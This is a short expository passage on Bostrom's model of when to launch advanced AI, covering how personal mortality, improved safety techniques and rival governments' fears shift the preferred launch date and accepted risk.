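Individuals can also disagree about when to launch. In Bostrom's model, someone with a 6% chance of dying each year would accept a risk of about 36% from launching if safety research cut that risk by 10% a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects from the new medicine, so launching this year instead of next adds almost nothing to that person's life expectancy. An elderly leader who considered only personal survival would therefore choose a much earlier date than most young citizens would.

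Better safety techniques could make this problem worse. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the frightened government would launch immediately instead of waiting about three years for the risk to fall to 9%. Humanity would be worse off if governments would have used those three years to agree on a longer wait. Otherwise the technique would still help, because the government would launch at a lower risk.

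Hurrying to build AI is a collective-action failure if governments do it because they fear one another and would all prefer to wait together. Suppose an agreement between rivals cut each government's yearly chance of destruction from 1% to 0.2%. Each would then wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 2%, which would take 23 years instead of eight. An agreement that reduces the danger of war can therefore delay a risky launch even if it never mentions AI.
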